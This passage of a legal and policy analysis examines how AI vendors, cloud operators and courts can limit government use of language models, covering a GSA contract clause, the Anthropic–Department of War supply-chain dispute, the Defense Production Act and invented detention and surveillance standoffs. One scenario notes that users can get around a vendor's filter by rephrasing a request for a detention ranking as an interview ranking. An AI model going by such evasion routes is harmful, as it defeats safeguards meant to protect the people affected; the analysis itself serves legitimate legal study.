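GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a "class deviation", a change to the agency's rules that takes effect before the formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to start adding it on 6 November to its Schedule contracts, the standing price lists from which agencies buy, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of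 AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. The clause governs GSA's contracts, so the Department of War can negotiate quite different terms in its own agreements.

Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) points out that the final text still overrides the vendor's commercial terms where they conflict. A usage policy on the vendor's website is therefore a weak basis for refusing anything, and a vendor that wants a limit should get it written into the order itself. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says that the government gets a licence to use the model, but not whether the licence keeps June's narrower scope. A vendor's lawyer should check the final text for that first, and then for whether any of March's ban on refusals remains.

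The government can stop using the model more freely than the vendor can change it. The government may suspend its use "at any time", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. The vendor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, according to Legal 500, with separate rules for emergencies. A vendor that gave notice on the day of Boasberg's order would still have been waiting when the Supreme Court vacated the order 23 days later. The vendor might be able to add a filter sooner, because FedScoop describes a seven-day deadline for reporting changes that make the model's answers materially worse, which seems to let the vendor act first and report afterwards.

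The clause also affects the evidence. Mondaq notes that it leaves logs and metadata out of "Data Outputs", part of the data the government owns, although the March draft had included them. Ownership doesn't determine whether a log must be produced, but the change removes one argument against a subpoena. But Legal 500 says that contractors must permanently delete the government's data, including backups, when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer says otherwise in writing. Anyone suing over the arrest programme should ask the judge for a preservation order well before then. MeriTalk describes a more helpful requirement for an audit trail that summarises the steps recorded when a system reasons, retrieves documents or acts through several stages. The agency can access that trail, so a judge could order the agency to produce it without involving the vendor.

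### Immunity for companies that help the executive

If a vendor doesn't stop, the people whom the agency arrested might sue it, but federal law sometimes protects contractors from such claims.

A government contractor's main protection from liability comes from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor building dikes for the government had washed away part of a family's land beside the Missouri River. The Supreme Court held that the contractor wasn't liable, because it had followed the government's instructions and Congress had the power to authorise the work. The protection fails if the contractor exceeded its instructions or the government couldn't validly give them. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Court refused to protect a marketing company that had violated the Navy's instructions and federal law by sending recruiting texts to people who hadn't agreed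 to receive them. In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026), it treated *Yearsley* as a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so a contractor whose defence is rejected before trial usually can't appeal until after the trial.

An AI vendor's defence would probably depend mostly on whether it acted before or after the injunction. Before a judge rules, the vendor can say that it followed instructions that looked valid. Afterwards, it would have to argue that an agency could validly authorise what a court had forbidden, which seems close to hopeless if the vendor knew about the order. No court has decided how *Yearsley* applies to a company whose model chose the names. One difficulty is that the agency may have told the vendor only to supply a general model, not to help with arrests.

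Congress can also protect companies after the fact. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some telephone companies helped the National Security Agency intercept communications without warrants. Customers sued AT&T in 2006, and a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. Congress then passed the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which required courts to dismiss such suits if the attorney general certified that certain conditions were met. For the disputed programme, it was enough that the company had a written request saying that the president had authorised the activity and that someone had determined it to be lawful. The judge could check only whether substantial evidence supported the certification. The suits failed, and in 2011 an appeals court upheld the immunity.

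The companies therefore needed only a letter saying the programme was lawful, even if that claim was wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that for a short period the letters had relied on the president's counsel, not the attorney general, for that claim. The immunity doesn't cover an AI vendor today, since it applied to help given between September 2001 and January 2007. The act's other protections are for surveillance under court orders and certain official directives, so they wouldn't cover ranking people for arrest. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies' output, separately protects companies that comply with orders under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

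The precedent still matters to a vendor's lawyers. Congress might later protect a company that keeps serving the executive, particularly if the company gets the request in writing. A vendor that cuts off an agency based on its own reading of a ruling has no comparable statute to rely on, and it may owe damages if a higher court disagrees. A cautious vendor will therefore want a court order that names it, and plaintiffs who want its help should probably ask the judge for one.

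## How the executive can compel, exclude or replace the vendor

If a vendor is reluctant to support a forbidden programme that the executive wants to continue, the executive can order the vendor to keep supplying the model, bar it from government business, or buy a model from someone else. In the last week of February 2026, the Trump administration threatened to compel Anthropic, excluded it from government work and reached an agreement with its main rival.

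That dispute was about limits in a contract. No judge had ruled against any use of Claude, and Anthropic wasn't taking the side of a court or of Congress. A vendor backed by a court order would have a stronger legal position. But the dispute is the best evidence so far of how an administration treats an American AI company that refuses a government request, and of how far judges will protect the company.

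### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. An "all lawful uses" clause could have permitted that surveillance.

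On 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the department, kept exchanging drafts, and Judge Lin later described their emails as respectful. But Michael could now hardly exempt Anthropic without weakening a rule meant for every vendor.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.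 Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

President Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, by directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies such as the Department of War were given six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised that ban.

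On 3 March, Hegseth made formal designations under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the department's national security systems, while Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, could affect contracts across the government. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, in September 2025. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

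Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under section 4713 must go to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin blocked the directives and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* covered the agencies and anyone acting in concert with them. It neither required the department to use Claude nor stopped it from moving to another vendor.

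The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Anthropic therefore remained excluded under section 4713 through the summer, even though it was protected from the other designation.

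Judge Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, favoured Anthropic on most claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's other challenge by 2 votes to 1. As MeriTalk explains, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and defence contract work, but the California ruling against the broader restrictions remains in place.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases in eight years is a small basis for a forecast, but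 the full court's decision to rehear the Boasberg contempt matter also suggests it is willing to step in.

### Where the two courts disagreed

The two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 defines it as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a system, maliciously add a function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Lin held that these words are aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

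Section 4713 refers to "any person" and ends its list with "otherwise manipulate". Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. In his view, the supplier's motive didn't matter. The National Law Review reports that he also thought Judge Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive under the narrower statute she applied. Both courts could therefore be right under the definitions they applied.

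Judge Henderson dissented. When a list ends in a general phrase, judges often read the phrase as covering only more of the same kind of thing. Since "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would have limited it to deceptive or subversive acts. She thought Congress was worried about foreign sabotage, and that the majority had left contractors to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation. (The Clearinghouse's summary reverses her view, apparently because someone left out a "not".)

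Henderson's reading seems better than the majority's. Every vendor shapes its model through training, so if motive is irrelevant, the definition covers almost all of them. The Secretary still has to find that excluding a vendor is necessary for national security, but judges usually defer to the executive on that question. The majority does have a fair textual point, since a person can manipulate something without meaning harm, and Congress chose broader words in 2018 than in the earlier statute.

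The courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude in ways hard to reconcile. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its military usage policy. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a critical defence system might therefore "fail to engage". The two accounts may differ because Lin was describing a model already on the department's systems, while Katsas was also worried about what Anthropic might train into the next one.

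Katsas also relied on instances where Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. The best-documented example is the CDC's blocked prompts, which didn't involve Claude Gov. A refusal by Claude Gov during a military task would have been much stronger evidence that a defence system might fail.

They disagreed most sharply about why the government acted. Judge Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave it a top-secret facility clearance and praised its work. Officials called it untrustworthy only after the dispute became public. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason for the designation, and Hegseth's post attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech, in violation of the First Amendment.

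The appeals court's majority noted that Anthropic had also advocated AI safety for years without retaliation. In the majority's view, the situation changed when the department asked for a term it considered essential and Anthropic refused. Both courts asked what was new in early 2026, and each found a plausible answer.

The refusal explains why the department would drop Anthropic, but not why civilian agencies had to stop using Claude or why military suppliers couldn't do unrelated business with Anthropic. Judge Lin reviewed those broad measures, while the D.C. Circuit was considering the narrower designation under section 4713. The government may have had a contractual reason for the exclusion and a retaliatory reason for the broader measures.

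Both statutes required Hegseth to find that less intrusive measures weren't reasonably available. Under section 3252, Judge Lin found only boilerplate statements to that effect. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees lacked the required discussion of alternatives. The risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, although the department's rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. The D.C. Circuit was more forgiving under section 4713, accepting that the department could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing every system that used Claude.

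The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Judge Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August, which required the government to give Hesai, a company it had labelled a Chinese military company, notice and a chance to answer before the label took effect. Five weeks later, the D.C. Circuit panel in Anthropic's case held that a chance to object afterwards was enough because the government needed to act quickly. This part of the ruling looks weak, because the government then allowed the department 180 days to remove the supposedly urgent threat.

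Judge Lin's decision doesn't bar every presidential order to drop a vendor. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company's passing references to statutes didn't prove it. A future administration might do better in court if it issued the order quietly, compiled a longer written record and didn't insult the vendor on social media. The vendor would also have more difficulty proving retaliation.

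### How a refusal that survives delivery can justify exclusion

Once a vendor has handed over the weights, the model's trained refusals are the only technical limit that works without the customer's cooperation. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the government can treat those refusals as a reason to exclude the vendor. A company might give up its filters, logs and ability to shut off the model to reassure the department, and still face a designation because of how it trained the model.

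The ruling doesn't make every refusal unlawful, and the department still chooses when to use the power. It could object to one company's refusals and tolerate the same refusals from another. A vendor that wants to keep the department as a customer would have a strong reason to ask which refusals officials dislike and remove them before delivery.

This would apply even if the vendor had added the refusal in order to support a judge's ruling. Suppose Anthropic trained its next model to decline a type of surveillance that a court had just found illegal. On the majority's reading, the refusal would still meet the definition despite the company's good motive. Anthropic could still argue, among other things, that it was unlawful to exclude it for obeying an order addressed to it. It would have much less protection if the ruling named only the government.

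An exclusion can also lead contractors to remove a product from systems the exclusion doesn't cover. The National Law Review notes that the contract clause bars contractors from using excluded products "as part of the performance of" a federal contract. Nobody has settled whether this covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports the work. A contractor with shared staff and software might decide that removing Claude everywhere would cost less than determining which uses the clause bars.

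Judge Lin described the same caution after the February directives. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it, and Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company was large enough to fight the government in two courts, and the D.C. Circuit noted that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller vendor might not survive until the final ruling. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

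### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth's other threat was to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic keep working. The 1950 Act lets the president require a company to accept orders that promote the national defence and fill them ahead of its other work. Congress must periodically renew most of the Act's powers, so a vendor's lawyer should first check that they are in force.

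The administration never carried out this threat, and no court has decided how the Act applies to a language model. Judge Lin treated the threat as evidence against the government, because it was odd to call the same product both essential to national security and a danger to it. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but forcing a suspected saboteur to deliver more software would make little sense.

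The Act is strongest when the vendor runs the model and wants to stop. In January 2001, the government used it to make natural gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility that the suppliers feared couldn't pay. Ordering the vendor to keep answering an agency's requests would be similar, because the vendor would be continuing a service it already sells.

It is less clear whether the government could also make the vendor drop its usage policy. Regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare are such terms. The government could reply that Anthropic already writes looser terms for military customers, so the bans are not regular terms. It might also argue that a supplier can't use its terms to decide how the military fights.

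Retraining would be harder to compel. A supplier can generally reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could say it doesn't sell a Claude without its safety training. The government would point out that Claude Gov was already a custom product. It might also cite March 2020, when President Trump used the Act to require General Motors to accept orders for ventilators, which it didn't normally make. But General Motors was already working on ventilators when he signed the order, so the episode doesn't show what happens when a company refuses to create a product.

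Anthropic could also bring a free-speech claim, since its choices about what Claude should refuse express a view about how people should use AI. Courts have barely considered that argument. A practical objection may matter more to the department. Its lawyers said they feared hidden changes in Anthropic's next model, and researchers whom the government had forced to retrain the model would be especially tempted to make them.

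The most extreme demand would be for the vendor to surrender its weights. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The Act now mainly gives the government power over orders. A vendor that sells access only through its own API could argue that it has never supplied its weights to anyone. Anthropic's argument would be weaker because it already delivers Claude Gov to the department and its contractors. If the government took the weights by some other route, the vendor would probably have a constitutional claim to compensation.

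When a cloud operator runs the model, the executive may not need the vendor. It could order AWS to keep serving Claude from GovCloud even if Anthropic withdrew its permission. AWS already supplies that service, and the Act's protection for companies that comply would help AWS if Anthropic sued. An operator with large government contracts might welcome an order that left it no choice.

The entries below are judgements about how the arguments would probably go.

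| Possible order | Vendor runs the model | Cloud operator runs the model | Agency holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the service going | Fairly strong case | Fairly strong case against the operator | Unnecessary |
| Drop the usage policy | Uncertain | Uncertain; the operator may have its own terms | Uncertain, but the policy doesn't stop the model running |
| Remove filters | Uncertain | Uncertain; the government could order the operator to do it | Unnecessary if the agency controls them |
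| Retrain the model to refuse less | Weak case | Weak case | Weak case; the agency could try it alone |
| Hand over weights | Weak case if the vendor never supplies them | Weak case; the operator may already have a copy | Unnecessary for this version; stronger case for the next |

The executive would face further problems if it used the Act in a conflict with a court. The Act covers the "national defense", which includes homeland security, but it defines homeland security mainly in terms of terrorism, so an immigration agency would have to explain why routine arrests qualified. A judge who had already enjoined the programme would also be unlikely to accept that an order from the executive excused the vendor from contempt.

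Enforcement is also awkward. A company that wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, and a person responsible risks up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the prison term would matter to its executives. To get the service restored quickly, the government would normally have to ask one federal judge to order the vendor to continue work that another judge had forbidden.

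### How quickly agencies can replace a vendor

The executive may not try to compel a vendor it can replace quickly. The February directive was an unusual test of how quickly it can do so, because dozens of offices had to stop using the same company's models at the same time. The figures come from the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, except for when the Pentagon expected to finish, which comes from what its lawyer said in July.

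| Agency | What happened | Days after the president's directive |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Announced the immediate suspension of Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared AI platform | 0 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude | 1 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended Claude for Government | 4 |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week | About 7 |
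| Department of War | Deadline for removing Anthropic's products | 186 |
| Department of War | Date by which its lawyer expected to finish | 215 |

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, also told its technicians to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. An immigration agency could therefore stop using a vendor within days. Because it controls its own network, it wouldn't have to wait for the vendor to hand over data or shut down an account.

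These figures measure how quickly agencies stopped using Claude, which is easier than replacing it. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to work out what depended on Claude and find alternatives. A few offices may have gone without a replacement. In the one clear case of replacement, a contractor for the Food and Drug Administration switched from Claude to a rival model, but the court didn't say how long the switch took or whether the rival worked as well.

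The comparison between civilian agencies and the Pentagon isn't quite fair either. The president told civilian agencies to stop immediately but gave the Pentagon six months, so the Pentagon had less reason to hurry. Judge Lin's injunction also let civilian agencies use Claude again after about four weeks, too soon to show how they would manage without it for longer. The 180 days were a deadline for an orderly removal during a military conflict, and the Pentagon might have finished sooner in an emergency.

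Even so, removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems was a bigger job. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks, according to the National Law Review. Contractors had built Claude into platforms that military users relied on, and they had to find it in each system, connect a replacement and test the result. A replacement also needs approval for the classified network where it will run, even if the same model is already available on an ordinary website.

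The department soon had other suppliers. OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on the day of the president's directive, and the contract documents obtained by The Intercept indicate that Google and xAI also have agreements for classified networks. An agreement doesn't guarantee a working replacement, but with three other frontier companies willing to serve the department, Anthropic couldn't expect to keep its position for long by holding out alone.

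Employees of two of those rivals, OpenAI and Google, filed a court brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Both companies have agreements with the same department, so sympathy among engineers is a poor guide to whether a company will refuse a contract. Engineers who feel strongly enough might still refuse to work on it.

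An agency's dependence on a model gives the vendor leverage only if the vendor can withdraw the model. Anthropic was hardest to replace on the classified networks, but it couldn't interrupt Claude Gov there, so the department could keep using the model while it spent months preparing to leave. Civilian agencies were more exposed to a vendor's decision to end service, but they could leave within a week.

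If Anthropic had run Claude Gov on its own servers, it could have stopped the service on 27 February and left military users without it while the department looked for a substitute. That gap might have lasted weeks or months, depending on how quickly OpenAI or another rival could take over each task. It would have given Anthropic far more power over the department than the company had, but it would also have given Hegseth a much better reason to use the Defense Production Act that afternoon.

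## Two standoffs worked through under each arrangement

In the first of two invented standoffs, an agency defies a judge, and in the second, the executive ignores a spending ban from Congress. In both, the vendor is willing to act, nobody in the executive backs down voluntarily, and a rival company can supply a similar model within a week. In practice, replacement may take longer. Some civilian agencies blocked Claude on the day of the president's directive in 2026, but replacing a model is harder than blocking one.

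### An invented case: the detention list

An immigration agency uses a model to choose 300 people a day for detention. One morning a federal judge enjoins the agency from using the model this way, and by noon the plaintiffs' lawyers have emailed the order to the vendor. The order names only the agency. The agency appeals and keeps using the model, without admitting that it is defying the order. Its lawyers say the model no longer "selects" people because an officer now signs off on every name.

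If the vendor runs the model behind its own API, it has the order, the account records and perhaps the requests. Suppose the programme has its own key. The vendor could suspend that key within the first hour, but it would do better to stop the automatic deletion of logs and have a lawyer read the order. Over the next two days, it asks the agency what the key is for, hears the argument about signatures, and asks the judge whether the order covers its service. The judge says yes, sooner than courts usually answer, and the vendor suspends the key at noon on Wednesday.

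The agency might run the files through its translation account, but the vendor would probably notice the extra traffic. The agency would also start moving to the rival. If the move takes seven days, the suspension prevents 2,100 forbidden selections (7 days × 300 a day). Officers can still select people by hand, which the judge hasn't forbidden.

The plaintiffs can then send the same order to the rival, with the judge's clarification attached. If every supplier stops two days after it starts and switching to the next takes seven days, the programme runs for only two days in nine. An agency with four suppliers would run out of them after 29 days (four spells of two days and three gaps of seven). But an official who expects this will download an open model in the first week, which is good enough to sort files. So the programme probably stops for a week or so and then resumes on the agency's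 own machines. By the sixth month the executive has probably excluded the vendor, but its saved logs may still help the judge decide whether officials were in contempt.

In a cloud operator's government region, the vendor gets the same email but can't see the requests or suspend the key. In the first hour, it can forward the order to the operator and ask the operator to keep its logs. During the week, it can press the operator to suspend the programme, and the operator will weigh that against its other federal business. If the operator withdraws only this vendor's model, the agency can switch that afternoon to another model the operator offers. The programme most likely continues, and six months later the operator may no longer offer the vendor's model.

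A court order directed at the operator would do more here than under any other arrangement, though. If the judge ordered the operator to suspend the programme's account, the agency would need new machines or a new cloud contract as well as a new model.

Suppose an immigration agency, which wouldn't normally use a classified cloud, has borrowed access to a military one because its files include secret intelligence. The vendor runs the safety stack there. The order is public but the agency's use of the model is secret, so only the vendor's cleared staff can connect the two. If the contract lets them look, they can check within an hour whether the classifiers have flagged any detention lists. Within a week the vendor can add a filter that blocks requests to rank people for detention, but users can get around it by asking for a ranking of people to interview.

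Staff who find a violation can't report it directly to the judge. They would need a secure court procedure or permission from the government, which is the party they would be giving evidence against. By the sixth month the department has probably told the vendor to remove the filter or leave. Whether the model keeps running without the vendor depends on who holds the weights and the machines. The programme most likely slows down but doesn't stop.

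With delivered weights, the vendor knows only what it reads in the order and the newspapers. In the first hour it can do little except save its own records. In the first week it can recall any engineers who work on the programme and offer the judge a sworn statement about how the model works. An engineer could point out, for example, that records on the agency's machines might show how often an officer rejected a name the model had suggested. The judge could then order the agency to produce those records to test the agency's account of the signatures.

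By the sixth month the vendor may have withheld a newer model, but the old one still sorts files, so the executive doesn't need to respond to the vendor. The programme stops only if the judge can make the officials stop it.

### An invented case: the banned surveillance programme

An intelligence office in the Department of War has bought phone-location records from data brokers and uses a model to work out which Americans meet each other. Congress adds a line to the annual spending law that forbids any spending on the programme from 1 October. The president signs the law because the rest of the government needs the money. The office's lawyers then write a secret memo saying that the ban covers buying new records but not analysing old ones, and the office continues its analysis.

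This time, the ban applies to officials and takes effect at midnight. There is no judge, plaintiff or list of accounts, and nobody emails the vendor. Under all four arrangements, the vendor will probably do nothing in the first hour because it doesn't know that anything has happened.

A vendor that runs the model might see tables of phone locations, but it can't tell whose phones they are or which budget pays for the work. In the first week, someone at the company might notice the ban and ask the contracting officer whether the work is lawful and funded. The officer says yes, and may well believe it. If the vendor still suspends the account, it is acting on its own reading of a statute over the executive's, without a court order to excuse a breach of contract.

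Suppose it does so in the second month. The office moves to the rival within a week. The plaintiffs' tactic of sending the order to each new supplier isn't available here, because there are no plaintiffs and no order. By the sixth month the programme is running on the rival's model, and the vendor is arguing with the government about money.

In the operator's region, the vendor can't see the tables and has to ask the operator to investigate. The operator may keep some traffic to check for abuse, but a government office analysing records it bought doesn't look much like abuse. In the first week, the vendor will probably get only a polite reply. Six months later the programme is still running and, unless a committee has subpoenaed the operator, the executive has hardly had to respond.

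The classified cloud gives Congress its best chance, because the vendor's cleared staff may be among the few people outside the government who know about the programme. Within a week they could add a filter for location tables, though the department would object that searching records it already has isn't surveillance. They could do more by telling Congress. Federal law lets employees of intelligence contractors take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who can pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. This process is slow, and anyone who uses it risks their career.

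Still, the committees could know about the memo by March, while Congress is working on the next year's budget. Congress could then refuse to fund the office at all, which doesn't need the president's signature. The executive's obvious response is to revoke the clearances of the vendor's staff before they can report anything else. The programme probably survives the six months, but its future is much less certain than under the other arrangements.

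With delivered weights, the vendor probably never finds out. It could read about the ban, guess that the office was using its model, and ask, but when Anthropic asked about a military operation, the question became evidence against the company. By the sixth month the vendor may have stopped sending new versions for its own reasons. The programme continues until the office loses its funding or a leak gives someone grounds to sue.

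### The outcomes, and what would reverse them

These are judgements about whether each programme would still be running, and the last column gives the assumption each result depends on most.

| Invented case | Arrangement | After an hour | After a week | In the sixth month | What would reverse the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detention list | Vendor-run API | Running | Stopped | Probably running on an open model | An early stay would prevent the pause; the lack of any substitute would make it last |
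| Detention list | Operator's region | Running | Running, perhaps on another model | Probably running | The judge orders the operator to suspend the account |
| Detention list | Classified cloud with vendor's safety stack | Running | Slowed by filters | Running, probably without the filters | The vendor also controls the weights or the machines |
| Detention list | Delivered weights | Running | Running | Running | The judge forces the officials to comply |
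| Surveillance | Vendor-run API | Running | Running | Running on a rival's model | No second supplier or suitable open model |
| Surveillance | Operator's region | Running | Running | Running | A court enjoins the programme and the operator obeys |
| Surveillance | Classified cloud with vendor's safety stack | Running | Perhaps slowed by filters | Probably running, but Congress may know | Congress cuts off the whole office |
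| Surveillance | Delivered weights | Running | Running | Running | A leak leads to an injunction that officials obey |

In the detention case, if an appeals court suspended the injunction on the first Friday, the agency would no longer be defying it, and the vendor should restore the key that day. Restoring it promptly would also be good evidence that the vendor had been following the courts and not its own politics.

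A partial stay would be harder to handle. If the appeals court let the agency use the model only for people with criminal convictions, the vendor might not be able to tell from a request whether someone had a conviction. Restoring the key might then help with forbidden detentions, but withholding it would obstruct lawful ones.

A rival supplier matters most when the vendor runs the model. If no other company would serve the agency and no open model was good enough, a suspension could stop either programme. Such a lack of alternatives is hard to imagine for sorting files, but easier to imagine for work at the edge of what models can do, such as finding serious software flaws.

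### When the customer is a court or a legislature

In both invented cases, the vendor was trying to help a court or Congress. But courts and Congress also buy AI services, and the executive could pressure a vendor to cut them off.

GSA (2025) announced a $1 deal that offered Claude to all three branches of government, but Congress and the judiciary had to approve it for themselves and buy it through their own contracts. The announcement names Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, although the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later described the product as Claude Gov. The difference matters because Anthropic could probably suspend a Claude for Enterprise or Claude for Government customer, but it can't shut down a Claude Gov model on the government's systems.

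The executive ended the offer on 27 February 2026. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA official in charge of federal purchasing, said the deal was no longer available to any of the three branches. Congress and the courts lost the discount because of a dispute between the president and Anthropic in which they had no part.

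They didn't necessarily lose Claude, since they could negotiate their own contracts. After Judge Lin's March injunction, GSA (2026) withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic's earlier status. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that House staff could use Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work. The Senate had cleared only the last three. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* attributes that approval to the Senate's own Sergeant at Arms, so blaming the White House for Claude's omission would be a guess.

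A court that lost access to its chatbot would be able to keep working for now. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 28.6 per cent of the federal judges surveyed had used ChatGPT and 0.9 per cent had used Claude. Only 0.9 per cent used any general-purpose AI tool daily. More had used the AI features in Westlaw, a legal research service (38.4 per cent), and losing Westlaw altogether would be a far bigger problem.

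Congress looks more exposed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, lawmakers and their staff use AI to prepare questions for hearings, draft amendments and sort constituents' mail. A vendor that stores those conversations may have a record of what a committee plans to ask the executive. Officials under investigation might want that record more than they want the vendor to switch anything off.

### The International Criminal Court's email dispute

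The closest real example involves office software rather than an AI model, and an international court rather than an American one. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague prosecutes war crimes and other grave offences. On 6 February 2025 President Trump sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's investigations of Americans and citizens of US allies. American companies that provided him with services risked criminal penalties, and the people responsible risked up to twenty years in prison.

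*Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The claim came from ICC staff, and Microsoft didn't respond to a request for comment. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later said that the company's actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ..." (*How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, 2026).

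Both accounts could be true. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* describes Microsoft as staying in contact with the court to keep services running when Khan's account was "disconnected". The court may therefore have kept its services even though Khan lost his account. Smith's statement is about the court and does not rule out that Microsoft played some part in closing Khan's account. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* treats the question of who disconnected him as unresolved.

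Whoever did it had an easier job than the vendor in the detention case. Sanctions apply to a named person, whose account a company can find in seconds without reading any messages. An injunction usually covers an activity, which the vendor has to recognise in the customer's traffic. This makes it technically easier for an executive to have one judge cut off than for a judge to have one programme cut off.

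The court responded by replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package developed by a German public company. It confirmed on 31 October 2025 that it was making the change. In early 2026 Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, said the court was still working with Microsoft. By late September, Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) had reported, citing the Financial Times, that the court no longer used Microsoft's software.

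Replacing Office was probably the easier part, because moving a huge collection of evidence without losing or altering anything is much harder than teaching people a new word processor. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* explains that the prosecutor's office also manages evidence with software from Relativity, a Chicago company that signed a five-year contract with the court in 2022. It began storing evidence with eVault, a Boston company, the following year.

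On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself, according to *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions. The government also issued licences that soften the effect. One lets American companies keep providing internet services, business software and cloud storage, with no stated end date, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* (2026). A broader licence for salaries, rent and routine services expires on 7 April 2027. Neither lets companies serve individually sanctioned officials, so an American cloud company may be allowed to host the court's files but have to lock out some of its judges.

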